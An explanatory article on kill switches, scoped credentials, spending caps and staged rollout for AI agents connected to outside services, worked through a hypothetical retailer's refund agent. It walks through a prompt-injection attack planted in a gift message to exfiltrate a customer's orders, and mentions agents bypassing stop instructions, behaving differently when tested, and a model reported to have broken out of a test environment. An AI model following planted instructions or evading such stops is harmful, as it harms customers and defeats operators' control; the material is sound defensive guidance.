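# Kill switches and incremental connector rollout for AI agents that act on external services

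## Agents, connectors and the ways to stop them

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. Companies use agents to answer customers, update records, send email and pay out money. For each of these jobs, the agent needs a connector, which is a link to one outside service, such as an order database or a payment company, along with the credentials to use it. Each connector adds something the agent can do wrong, either because the model makes a mistake or because an outsider has planted instructions in text the model reads. Incremental connector rollout means adding connectors one at a time and opening each to a small share of the work before widening it. A kill switch is a control outside the agent that stops it from acting on outside services. It can apply to one connector, one agent or all agents.

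A hypothetical online retailer has a support agent that handles 2,000 conversations a day, or about 83 an hour if they arrive evenly. The agent now only writes replies. The retailer wants to add four connectors in this order: order lookup, which only reads the status of a purchase; ticket notes, which writes to the internal record of a customer's case; outbound email, which sends messages in the retailer's name; and refunds, which returns money through a payment company. All except order lookup produce effects, which are changes that an agent causes in an outside service.

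### How one refund happens

A customer writes that a parcel never arrived and asks for a refund. The retailer's software sends the model the message and a list of tools, each with a name, description and input format. The model responds with a structured request, such as `issue_refund` with an order number and an amount. This request changes nothing until the retailer's program executes it, because the model "never runs anything on its own", as Anthropic explains in *How tool use works*.

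The program does so with ordinary code. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, which gives refunds for lost orders as an example, advises letting this code supply any value it already has, such as the order number. The model then cannot fill in the wrong number. The code attaches the retailer's credential and sends the request to the payment company, which checks the credential and records a refund without seeing the conversation that led to it. The code returns the result to the model, which writes a reply to the customer or outputs another call. OpenAI tells developers to expect several calls in one response, so a single complaint can trigger a refund and an email together.

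Somewhere along this path the refund reaches its commit point, the moment after which the tool can no longer revoke the effect by itself. Khan (2026) uses the term in *Stop Means Stop*, a study of the stop functions in agent software. Software can cancel a Stripe refund only while the refund has the status `requires_action`, according to Stripe's *Cancel a refund*, and only payment methods that need a further step from the customer enter that status. An ordinary card refund therefore passes its commit point when Stripe accepts the request. Staff can sometimes still cancel a card refund by hand in the web dashboard, provided that Stripe has not processed it as a reversal of the original charge, according to Stripe's *Canceling a refund*. The customer sees the credit some 5 to 10 business days later, as Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments* notes, but the agent's software cannot take the refund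 back during that time.

Any automatic refusal therefore has to happen before the request reaches the payment company. It can happen in a gateway, a program between the agent and the services that passes calls on or refuses them. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends a gateway because it lets staff inspect calls for odd patterns, such as a sudden spike in their rate. The retailer can put a gateway in front of all four connectors because its own code makes the calls. But Anthropic runs web search and code execution on its own servers, and the operation has usually finished by the time the customer's program receives the response. For such tools, the customer has to decide what to allow when it enables them.

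### What a credential permits

The credential in the refund example is usually a token. *OAuth 2.0* (Hardt, 2012), a widely used standard for granting software access to an account, describes two kinds. An access token is a time-limited credential that a service accepts as proof of permission. A refresh token is used to obtain new access tokens when old ones expire. An operator who cancels only the access token may therefore stop very little, because the software can use the refresh token to get another access token and continue.

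Tokens replaced the older practice of giving the account's password to every program that needed access. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2021), from the internet standards body IETF, explains that an owner who shares a password cannot cut off one program without changing the password and cutting off all of them. With a separate token for each of its four connectors, a retailer can use a kill switch to close refunds and leave order lookup open.

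Each token also has a scope, the set of operations and data it permits. A token that only permits reading orders cannot pay a refund, whatever the model outputs. Many connectors now follow the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that the Agentic AI Foundation describes as a shared contract between models and outside tools. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows a service to list only the tools that the caller's scopes permit. A service that does this never shows the refund tool to a model that isn't allowed to use it.

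Together, the scopes determine the agent's blast radius, which is the most damage a faulty or hijacked agent could do with the access it holds. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cyber security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, uses the same term when it recommends containment measures. In one of its scenarios, which is close to the retailer's case, a company gives a support-ticket agent a third-party scheduling component with broad access. An attacker takes over the component, uses permissions that nobody rechecks, and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

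Stripe sends refunds only to the payment method used in the original charge. A hijacked agent could therefore use the retailer's refund connector to refund orders that shouldn't be refunded, but it could not send the money to a stranger's bank account. Outbound email has no comparable limit unless the retailer builds one.

### Five meanings of "stop"

A promise that staff can stop the agent may refer to any of five measures, and they differ mostly in what they leave running.

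The weakest way to stop an agent is to tell it to stop, either in the conversation or in the standing instructions that the model receives. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may bypass even system-level instructions in pursuit of their objectives. The retailer cannot count on compliance from an agent that is already malfunctioning or hijacked, which is when it most needs the stop. TechTarget, a trade publication, overstates the case when it asserts that an agent able to ignore a kill switch will ignore it. An instruction also does not shut down the program, revoke the credentials or cancel any call that the model has already output.

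Pausing for approval holds a proposed action until a person decides on it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines a pause as a suspension that lasts until a set condition resolves or an optional time limit runs out, after which execution resumes. Under this definition, if nobody answers within the time limit, the action goes ahead unless a later check refuses it. A pause does not necessarily need a live process. Caldeira (2026), in *Non-Blocking Human-in-the-Loop Agents*, describes how the Model Context Protocol's July 2026 version lets an agent wait for a human without keeping a connection open.

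Pausing an action leaves everything else running. Khan tested five frameworks (software packages for building agents) that can require approval before an action. In all five, a second action from the same step went through while the first was waiting. If the retailer's model requests a refund and an email announcing it in the same step, the email may go out while a supervisor is still reviewing the amount.

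Cancelling a run ends one execution of the agent, which for the retailer means roughly one conversation. In most systems the cancellation is a request to other software. The Model Context Protocol allows a service to ignore the request if the work has already finished or cannot be cancelled. According to Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation*, the protocol's toolkit for the Ruby programming language does not terminate tool code by force, so the code has to check for the signal and exit. *Nexus* (2026) reports a small test in which a job of twelve writes was cancelled after the third. Code that checked for the signal before every write stopped there, while code without the check completed all twelve, eight or nine of them after the system had responded to the cancellation.

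Cancelling a run therefore does not stop other conversations, or tool code that does not check for the cancellation signal. Ending all conversations this way can be slow. According to a comparison of frameworks in *Airlock* (2026), A2A, a protocol agents use to pass tasks to one another, has no command that cancels everything, so the operator has to list the tasks and cancel each one.

Removing access to one service disables that connector but leaves the agent running. The retailer revokes the refund tokens, or sets the gateway to refuse refund calls, and later refund requests fail. The agent can still use its other three connectors, and the payment company still processes refunds it has already accepted. The agent may also keep sending emails that promise refunds it can no longer pay, until someone changes its instructions or closes the email connector too.

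The last measure is to shut down the agent or cut it off from its model. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that in August 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to keep the ability to "pull the plug" on an agent. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, this includes restricting network access and communication with the infrastructure that runs the model. After a shutdown, the outside services keep running and keep whatever they have accepted. The credentials also stay valid unless someone revokes them, so a second copy of the agent or a thief who has the tokens could still use them.

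Removing access and shutting down can both serve as kill switches, because neither depends on the agent's cooperation. Product vocabulary tends to blur the distinction between kill switches and other controls. TechTarget counts session quarantines and circuit breakers among the types of AI kill switch, but a session quarantine is a pause, and a circuit breaker triggers some other kind of stop, for example when spending passes a limit. A single button may also combine several measures but leave gaps. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), on the software that surrounds a model, treats what "Stop" does to running tools, open approval requests, helper agents and later requests as separate decisions. In one failure it lists, an approval request stays on the screen after a stop, and a late click on "Allow" still runs the step.

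### Why stopping is not undoing

Even a kill switch that works perfectly only prevents further effects. A Gulf News opinion article on business use of agents gives the example of an agent changing customer records, where stopping further changes does not correct those already made. The Australian Signals Directorate likewise lists interrupting a task, approving decisions and reversing actions afterwards as separate points of human control.

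Whether and how the retailer can undo an agent's action depends on the connector. The retailer can restore a ticket note if the ticket system keeps earlier versions. It cannot recall an email after handing it off for delivery, and can only send a correction. It may be able to cancel a card refund manually, but once that is no longer possible, it can only ask the customer to return the money. Order lookup makes no changes that need reversing, but if the agent has shown one customer's address to another, the retailer cannot undo the disclosure.

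Undoing an agent's actions also requires access. If the retailer's correction software uses the same token as the agent, revoking that token disables both. Staff must cancel card refunds by hand anyway, and those who log in to the dashboard with their own accounts can still do so after the token is revoked.

### A company's own agent and a whole model

Much of the public debate about kill switches concerns a different device, one that halts a model serving many customers at once. IT Brew reports that in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, two members of the US Congress proposed a law requiring developers of the most powerful models to keep the ability to halt them. The Indian Express (2026) describes the obstacles, including data centres in many places with their own backup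 systems, disruption to services that depend on the model, and the unsettled question of who should control the switch. Gulf News also points out that a provider does not control copies of its system that others operate.

The retailer is a deployer, an organisation that runs an agent for its own purposes. Its problem is much smaller, because it only needs to stop one agent from acting on a handful of services. It holds the tokens and runs the program that sends the calls, so it can do this without the developer's help and without knowing where the model runs. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security, a company that monitors agents, told IT Brew that a universal switch is "near impossible to implement today" and recommended that IT teams control their own agents.

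When an agent comes inside purchased software, it is less clear who can stop it. IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer controls the kill switch. A retailer whose helpdesk vendor holds the refund tokens should find out before launch whether the retailer can revoke them directly at the payment company.

A model-wide stop would not meet the retailer's needs either. *Cyber roundup the risk of falling behind*, from the English accountancy body ICAEW, reports that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 became unavailable to the public over safety concerns days after its release in June 2026. A retailer that relied on this model would have lost its agent without choosing when, while its tokens stayed valid and the refunds already accepted continued to customers' banks. If its software had switched automatically to a backup model, the agent would have kept issuing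 refunds.

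## Choosing the first connector and limiting what it can do

Much of the damage an agent could do depends on decisions the retailer makes before any connector goes live. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to first ask how much autonomy a system needs, then examine its prompts, tools, networks and services for what could go wrong. If most customers only want to know where their parcels are, order lookup may be the only connector worth building.

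### Listing and ranking the candidates

For each connector it still wants, the retailer lists everything the connector can read or change. The list should come from the operations the service offers, since a connector's name may describe only part of what it does. "Order lookup" might return a delivery address and a gift message typed by a stranger as well as the status of a parcel. An outsider can plant instructions for the model in the gift message, an attack called prompt injection.

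Such a list can go out of date. Asana, the project-management software company, offers its tools to agents through an MCP server, a program that uses the Model Context Protocol. According to Asana's developer documentation, every authorisation covers all the tools available now and any that Asana adds later. A customer of such a service should keep its own list of permitted tools at the gateway and refuse calls to anything else. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends such a list, covering both tools and their versions, with regular checks.

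The retailer then compares the candidates by whether staff can reverse each connector's actions, how bad its worst single action would be, and how much text from outsiders it puts in front of the model. The worst action depends heavily on the limits placed on the connector, so the table shows it with and without those limits.

| Connector | Can staff reverse it? | Worst single action without limits | Worst single action with limits | Outside text it brings in |
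|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | Changes nothing, but a disclosure is permanent | Shows one customer another's address | Shows customers their own orders | Gift messages, delivery notes |
| Ticket notes | Yes, if the system keeps earlier versions | Overwrites a case history | Adds one false note | None, but passes customers' words to later readers |
| Outbound email | No | Sends private data to any address | Sends a customer the wrong standard message | None, unless it also reads replies |
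| Refunds | Sometimes, by hand | Refunds the largest order in full | Refunds $50 wrongly | Almost none |

The retailer's plan to add order lookup first, then ticket notes, email and finally refunds is sound with these limits in place, but not without them. An email connector that can write anything to anyone is more dangerous than a refund connector that can only return money to the card used for the purchase, so a retailer that wants free-form email should probably add refunds before it.

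The three points can also rank connectors differently. Order lookup brings in the most outside text, but it still goes first because the agent can then only look up orders and reply, which limits what planted instructions can make it do. Instructions planted in a gift message become more dangerous once the agent can send email, so the retailer has to repeat the ranking whenever it adds a connector. Adding up scores for the three points would hide this change in risk.

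### An account and a credential of its own

The agent should have its own account in each service, separate from any employee's. Asana's server instead records everything an agent does under the name of the user who authorised it, so staff who later read the log cannot tell from the name whether the employee or the agent changed a record. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an attacker who approves payments under a procurement agent's trusted identity, which leaves ordinary-looking logs and delays detection. According to DIGIT, the National Cyber Security Centre wants each agent to have an identity that distinguishes it from human users and from individual systems. The Australian agency also recommends a register of agents and their keys, which staff periodically compare with the agents that are running. Services should refuse any key that is missing from the register.

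Borrowing a user's account does have the advantage of limiting the agent to that user's permissions. With Asana's tokens, for example, a junior employee cannot use the agent to reach a director's files. If the agent has its own, broader account, someone with few permissions can get it to do what they could not do themselves, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem.

The retailer's customers have no accounts at the payment company for the agent to use, so the retailer needs a separate account for the agent and a check on every request. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised, so security teams have to verify on whose behalf the agent is acting. For order lookup, the retailer's code can take the customer's identity from the website login and attach it to each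 request. The model then cannot request anyone else's order, whatever the conversation contains.

Each connector also needs its own credential, so that staff can shut off one connector at a time and a stolen credential gives an attacker less access. The Australian Signals Directorate lists keys that never change and keys shared by several agents among those that attackers can steal. Asana issues tokens that work only with its MCP server, not its regular API, so a stolen token gives access to only part of the product.

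### Less access, for less time

A new connector is best limited to reading at first. If an agent can only read orders for its first weeks, staff can see which orders it picks and how it misreads them while its mistakes cannot alter any records. Some connectors have a setting for this. Pkg Stats' *MCP Server for Asana* describes a community-built connector with a read-only mode that disables all write operations. But the connector's own program enforces that mode, and the token it uses may still permit writing. A credential that the service itself restricts to reading is safer, since it stays restricted if someone steals it or changes the connector's settings.

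When the retailer does allow writing, it should permit only the smallest useful operation. For ticket notes, the agent should be able to add a note to the open case but not edit or delete earlier ones. The Australian Signals Directorate's examples of excessive scope include a calendar assistant that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only the requesting user's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. In another of its scenarios, an agent that installs software updates has write access to the whole file system. An insider asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both.

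Some services offer no scopes to narrow. With Asana's MCP connection, for example, the agent's access depends entirely on the permissions of the account it uses. The customer can still create an account for the agent and add it only to the projects it needs. Administrators should also check how widely a new connector applies before they switch it on. According to Anthropic's setup instructions for connecting Asana to its Claude Tag product, the first credential for a service is active in every workspace and channel as soon as an administrator saves it, unless the administrator has already limited where it applies.

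Short-lived access tokens limit how long access lasts, and Asana's last one hour. The National Cyber Security Centre recommends the shortest workable lifetime, and Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* adds that organisations should revoke elevated access once a task is complete. A one-hour lifetime helps against a thief who has only the access token, but it does little against a faulty agent, because the agent's software can use its refresh token to get a new access token.

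### How a cap fixes the worst case

Even a narrow scope rarely limits how often an agent can act or how much money it can move. A credential that permits refunds may permit a thousand of them. The retailer therefore needs caps on both, enforced by its own code or gateway outside the model.

Suppose the retailer allows the agent 20 refunds a day of no more than $50 each. However badly the model behaves, it can pay out at most 20 × $50 = $1,000 a day, or $3,000 if nobody notices over a three-day weekend. Both limits are necessary. With only the $50 limit, a fault that issued a $50 refund in each of the day's 2,000 conversations would cost $100,000. If the agent were limited only to 20 refunds a day, the loss would depend on the prices of the 20 most expensive orders an attacker could find.

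The arithmetic holds only if the counter is sound:

- It covers all copies of the agent together. If four copies each keep their own count, the real limit is 80 refunds.
- It reserves a place before sending the request. Otherwise two conversations can both read a count of 19 and both go ahead.
- It counts a refund whose result never came back, since the payment company may have accepted it.
- It uses a rolling 24 hours. A counter that resets at midnight allows 20 refunds just before and 20 just after, or $2,000 within minutes.
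- It limits the total per order as well, so that the model cannot split a $200 refund into four of $50.

If the code cannot reach the counter, it should refuse the refund.

At 83 conversations an hour, a fault that refunded everyone would use up the daily refund cap in about a quarter of an hour, and legitimate customers would then have to wait for staff. Reaching the cap so early would also be a useful alarm, because a supervisor can recognise 20 refunds before half past nine as unusual.

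Email needs a different kind of cap, because a single message can do harm. A limit of 100 emails a day would not stop the first one from disclosing a customer's address to the wrong person. Limiting recipients matters more. The retailer's code fills in the email address on file for the customer in the conversation, and the model cannot enter a different one. The retailer can also add a rate limit, such as one email per conversation, and restrict the content to standard messages with only a few details for the model to fill in. Order lookup should have a rate limit too, since a sudden run of lookups may be the first sign that someone is collecting data.

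### Why one at a time

Even with these limits, connectors can interact in unplanned ways. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may chain tools in unexpected sequences, turning minor errors into major ones. Any two connectors can form such a sequence, and the number of pairs grows faster than the number of connectors. In general, *n* connectors make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten connectors make 45.

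Adding the ten connectors one at a time gives staff fewer explanations to consider when something breaks, although it doesn't reduce that total. If all ten go live together and a fault appears, the cause could be any of the ten connectors or any of the 45 pairs, which makes 55 candidates. If nine have been running well and the fault appears after the tenth goes live, staff can first check the tenth connector and its nine pairings with the older ones, or ten candidates. For the retailer's four connectors, there would be ten candidates if all went live together and four if the last were added alone.

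The newest connector is the most likely cause of a fault, but there are other possibilities. An older fault may have gone unnoticed until then, or the model's developer may have updated the model in the same week. The service may also have added a tool, as Asana reserves the right to do. The retailer should therefore avoid changing the model or its instructions on the day it adds a connector. It can quickly test the new connector by switching it off. If the fault continues, the cause is probably something else.

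Some faults appear only when three connectors are used together, and ten connectors make 120 groups of three. No team will examine them all by hand, so it is more practical to look for the combination of abilities that makes a group dangerous.

### Safe parts that leak data together

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025) warns against giving one agent the best-known dangerous combination of capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can plant an instruction in the content, and the agent may fetch the private data and send it out.

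The retailer could create this combination without noticing. For example, an attacker might order a cheap gift for a customer, Anna, with a gift message that says to look up her other orders and email them to the attacker's address. A few days later, Anna asks the agent where her parcel is. Order lookup returns the gift message along with the status, and the model follows the instruction. With only order lookup, the agent could retrieve Anna's other orders but show them only to her, and with only email, it would never see the gift message or the orders. With both, it can send Anna's purchases and home address to the attacker. Each call uses a valid credential and stays within its scope, so neither service's access checks would block it.

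Fixing the recipient to the address on file blocks this route, because the email would go to Anna herself. But if the agent can write free-form email, an attacker could still use the gift message to make it send Anna a fraudulent payment link from the retailer's own address, which is why the agent should send only standard messages. The chat reply can also leak data because, as Willison points out, a link the user clicks or an image that loads from an outside server can carry stolen data. The retailer should therefore strip unfamiliar links and images from replies before it launches even order lookup.

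A single connector can supply all three abilities, so a team can't rule out the combination by counting connectors. In a case Willison describes, GitHub's MCP server could read public issues that anyone might have written, open private repositories, and publish their contents in a proposed code change.

Meta turned the same idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties within a session: handling untrustworthy input, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to change state or communicate externally (quoted in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two*, 2025). Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) uses the example of an email assistant that reads messages from strangers, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. The third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changes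 such as refunds. The retailer's refund agent has all three properties, since it reads customers' messages, uses a payment system and moves money. For agents with all three, Meta asks for supervision such as human approval, according to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*.

The rule leaves a gap because it applies only "within a session". Suppose an attacker gets the support agent to copy an instruction into a ticket note. The next day, a separate billing agent that never speaks to customers reads the note as an internal record and acts on it. If the retailer classes the note as trusted, each session appears to have only two of the properties, even though the attacker's text has reached the payment system. The retailer can close this gap by treating anything that originated with a customer as untrusted wherever it later appears.

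Filters that try to recognise malicious instructions protect less well than removing one of the three abilities. In June 2025, Willison wrote that stopping 95% of attacks is a failing grade in web security. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Newer models may resist better, but in August 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre still advised organisations not to rely solely on a model's built-in safeguards.

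### A fault in the service itself

All these measures assume that the service enforces its own permissions correctly. Asana's MCP server, released on 1 May 2025, had a bug that could expose information from one organisation to MCP users in others. The bug was apparently present from the release, but Asana did not discover it until 4 June, 34 days later, when it took the server offline. It notified potentially affected customers on 16 June. The security company UpGuard (2025) quotes the notice that Asana sent to customers.

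Asana stressed that nobody had hacked it, and UpGuard found no indication that other users had viewed the exposed data. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* describes the platform as "leaking data for a month", but Asana said only that exposure had been possible in its notice. Lee Neely, in SANS NewsBites' *Experimental MCP Server Exposed Asana Data* (2025), attributes the flaw to incomplete enforcement of access control.

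Read-only access would not have protected customers, because the fault let other organisations read their data. An account with narrower access might have, but the public descriptions do not make clear whether the exposure depended on the permissions of the affected customer's account or those of the user who saw the data. Staying unconnected did protect organisations, since Asana's notice went to those with at least one user of the server. An organisation that had waited six weeks after the release to connect would have avoided the fault. One case cannot establish how long to wait, but it is a reason to count a connector's newness against it in the ranking.

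Asana gave customers little information on its public status page while the server was down. The copy in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025) lists "maintenance" from 5 June and first mentions a bug on 16 June, the day before the server returned. The retailer should treat an unexplained connector outage as a possible security incident and ask the service for the reason. It should also make sure that its agent does not reconnect by itself. Asana prevented automatic reconnection by resetting all connections, so each customer had to reconnect manually.

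A service provider may also consider connecting to be at the customer's own risk. Atlassian, another maker of workplace software, calls using such connections "a customer-elected action" and advises organisations to take precautions before deploying agents on their data.

### What this order costs

Adding connectors one at a time delays the later ones. If the retailer watches each connector for two weeks before adding the next, refunds go live six weeks after order lookup, and staff pay every refund by hand until then. With ten connectors, the last would go live 18 weeks after the first. The retailer can shorten this by building and testing the next connector while the current one runs. It can also give unrelated jobs to separate agents. If the agents share no data and pass no work to each other, each can receive a new connector in the same week without making faults harder to trace.

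The other drawback is the staff time that approvals take, which tight caps increase. If 100 of the day's 2,000 conversations end in a justified refund and the agent may issue only 20, staff have to handle the other 80. At a minute each, that takes 80 minutes, which a support team can manage. Approving an email in every conversation, at 15 seconds each, would take more than eight hours, and few people would read carefully for that long.

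Evoke Security (2025) argues that human approval shifts the burden to the user, "which we know fails", but it offers no data and sells a competing kind of protection. Software makers do seem to be moving away from requiring approval for each action. In 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on three subscription plans, as Willison notes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. This mode lets its programming agent, Claude Code, proceed without asking about each step. The change is evidence that Anthropic is confident in the feature, but it is little evidence that a support agent can safely pay refunds without approval.

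The retailer can use the caps to reserve a supervisor's time for larger or unusual refunds, while those within the limits go through automatically. If the queue still grows too long to review carefully, raising the per-refund limit from $50 to $80 will shorten it but increase the daily worst case from $1,000 to $1,600.

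## Widening use in stages and deciding when to go on

Raising a refund limit or letting more customers reach the agent is safer in small steps, with evidence gathered from each step before the next. Software engineers have long used staged rollouts for new versions of ordinary programs, and they call the small first group of users a canary. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a book on training software by trial and error, describes a typical path for safety-critical systems: offline tests, replay, passive observation, a limited live release, and full use only after the operator has tested rollback. The retailer's refund connector can follow much the same path.

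### Replaying past cases

The retailer first runs the agent on conversations that staff have already handled. The agent receives the customer's messages and the order as it stood at the time, and a dummy program stands in for the payment company. Staff then compare the agent's refunds with the ones they paid. A month of records contains about 60,000 conversations and 3,000 justified refunds, so even a mistake that occurs once in 1,000 conversations should turn up dozens of times, without affecting any customer.

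OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) measured how well replay predicts live behaviour. Researchers took ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's reply and had a new model write another. They used the new replies to estimate how often the new model would misbehave in each of 20 ways, then checked the estimates against real use after release. The median estimate was off by a factor of 1.5, and the largest errors were roughly ten times greater. The method could not measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

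Tests built from real conversations are also harder for a model to recognise as tests, which matters because the Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may change their behaviour during evaluations. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 labelled real traffic as a test 5.4% of the time and replayed traffic 5.1% of the time, but it labelled conventional test sets as tests almost every time.

An agent tested on old conversations may ask for something the employee never requested, such as a photo of a damaged box, and the record then contains no answer. The digital bank Nubank avoids this problem by using a simulator that plays the customers and invents the results of tool calls. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simulator exposed failed tool calls and a server set up without the component that reads tool calls. Across four versions of one agent,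 simulated and live scores had a correlation of 0.74. With so few versions, however, chance would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about a quarter of the time. The simulated customers also wrote much more than real ones. Customers wrote 50 words or fewer in 89% of real conversations, compared with 22% of simulated ones. Because the tool results were invented, the simulation could not show how the bank's real systems would respond.

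### Live cases without live refunds

In the next stage, shadow mode, the agent works on current conversations and records what it would do, while staff settle each case as before. Staff should not see the agent's proposal until they have decided, so that their decision remains an independent check. Shadow mode exposes the agent to situations missing from past cases, such as a new promotion, a courier strike or a new kind of fraud.

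Shadow mode also exposes the agent to live timing. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports experiments with embodied agents, which control a robot or other physical device. Per test run, shadow mode exposed 17 cases of drift from policy and 8 of unstable retrying that isolated testing had missed. Unstable retrying matters for refunds because an agent that retries after a slow response may pay twice. Shadow mode can only partly test for this, since the payment company never receives a request and so never responds slowly.

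Shadow mode is safest when the agent has no refund token, because then a wrong setting cannot turn a proposed refund into a payment. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide to staged release, warns that artificial traffic sent to a billing system could charge real customers' cards. The shadow agent's ticket notes should also go to a separate store, or staff and other agents will read them as records of what happened.

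### From staff to every customer

The first real refunds go to employees. They place small orders, ask the agent for their money back, and check that it arrives, that a repeated request pays only once, and that the company's books match. If something goes wrong, the retailer can ask the employee to return the money. But employees are few, know how the agent works, and have little reason to cheat it, so their tests are better at finding faults in the connections between systems than errors in the agent's judgment.

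Customers come next, starting with perhaps 5% of them, or 100 conversations a day. The retailer should pick them at random by account. If it picked by conversation, a customer whom staff had denied a refund could keep opening new chats until one reached the refund agent, which would take 20 attempts on average. Picking by account also keeps each customer's conversations in the same group. Otherwise, as Google describes, a response from the new version can change a user's next request, which the old version may then have to handle.

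Staff need separate figures for customers in the rollout and those outside it. In Google's example, a fault that breaks 20% of requests in a 5% group raises the overall error rate by only one percentage point, which can look like ordinary noise. Comparing the 5% group with the other 95% of customers on the same days is fairer than comparing this week with last week, which would mix the effect of the agent with that of any sale or public holiday.

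Giving the agent a larger share of customers tests whatever depends on volume. At 25%, the agent would receive about 25 justified refund requests a day, more than its cap of 20, so the retailer would find out whether staff can keep up with the overflow. Full release brings in the customers with the strangest orders. It also removes the comparison group, so the retailer may want to keep a few per cent of customers on the old process for another month.

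### More users or more freedom

The retailer can increase the share of customers the agent serves or let the agent do more without approval. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends increasing agents' access and autonomy gradually, using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce them. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates limits on traffic from limits on permissions. The paper suggests that shadow mode or human approval may suit a trial better than live execution when an agent can modify records.

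Giving the agent more customers and removing supervisor approval at the same time multiplies the risk. Suppose a retailer's agent proposes a wrong refund in 2% of conversations and a supervisor catches nine out of ten. With 5% of customers, the agent proposes two wrong refunds a day, and one gets through every five days. Widening to 25% with approval still in place raises that to one a day, while removing approval at 5% raises it to two a day. If the retailer does both, ten wrong refunds go out a day, 50 times as many as before. If complaints rise, staff can't tell whether the new customers are different or the supervisor had been catching more than they realised.

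Whether to serve more customers or drop approval first depends mostly on how long the reviewing takes. If a supervisor approved every refund, the retailer could use the agent for all its customers with about two and a half hours of review a day, and it would quickly learn how often the agent is wrong. Approving every email would take far too long, so for email the retailer should keep the share of customers small until it is ready to drop approval.

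A pilot in Utah expands only the agent's freedom from one phase to the next. The agent, made by Doctronic, may renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). According to Healthesystems, a physician reviews the first 250 patients' renewals before they go to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards. According to Fortune (2026), the first threshold is instead 250 renewals in each category of medication. The difference is large, because 250 patients spread evenly over 192 drugs would be little more than one patient per drug.

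The pilot was still in its first phase when Doctronic's results for the first five months came out. The agent had recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Without prior review, about one in eleven recommended renewals would have gone out against a physician's judgment. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated none of the disagreements above "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

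Some products control only the number of users. Microsoft's *Staged rollout for connectors* describes a feature that lets an administrator name up to 100 users and 15 groups. Only they see the connector's data in Microsoft's search and its Copilot assistant, subject to their existing permissions. The administrator can add or remove people at any time. This helps reveal whether a connector shows people files they shouldn't see. But Microsoft describes no setting for a random share of traffic, for approving or capping an agent's actions, or for conditions that must hold before the next expansion. The feature applies only to Search and Copilot, so an administrator should not rely on it to restrain an agent that reaches the same data by another route.

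Under the heading "Stop staged rollout", Microsoft tells administrators to choose "End Staging". This removes the restriction, so the connector's results start appearing to everyone in the organisation who has access. The feature is therefore not a kill switch either, although someone in a hurry could mistake it for one because of the wording.

### Why a small share limits the damage

Suppose a fault makes the agent pay a wrong refund in a proportion *p* of conversations. If the retailer has *N* conversations a day and the agent handles a share *s* of them, it pays *s*·*N*·*p* wrong refunds a day. Nobody notices a pattern until *k* of them have gone out. A further fixed time *L* then passes before someone recognises the cause and shuts the connector, and wrong refunds continue during that time. The total is

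*k* + *s*·*N*·*p*·*L*

With *N* = 2,000, *p* = 2%, *k* = 6 and *L* = 3 days, the retailer pays 6 + 2,000 × 0.02 × 3 = 126 wrong refunds if it launches to everyone. At a 5% share, it pays 6 + 0.05 × 2,000 × 0.02 × 3 = 12. If each refund is $50, the fault costs $6,300 in a full launch and $600 at a 5% share.

Staging reduces only *s*·*N*·*p*·*L*, the expected number of wrong refunds issued after the sixth and before the connector closes. The first six happen at any share, though they take longer to accumulate at a small one. The connector closes *k*/(*s*·*N*·*p*) + *L* after launch, which is about 3 days for a full launch and 6 days at 5%.

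| Share of conversations | Wrong refunds a day | Total before the connector closes | Days until it closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4 | 7 | 18 |
| 5% | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| 25% | 10 | 36 | 3.6 |
| 100% | 40 | 126 | 3.2 |

The smallest share is therefore not always the best. Cutting the share from 5% to 1% avoids about five more wrong refunds but triples the time it takes to notice the fault. A stage also has to last longer than it takes to notice the fault. If the retailer widened from 5% after four days, eight wrong refunds would already have gone out without anyone recognising the fault, and wrong refunds would continue at the higher rate.

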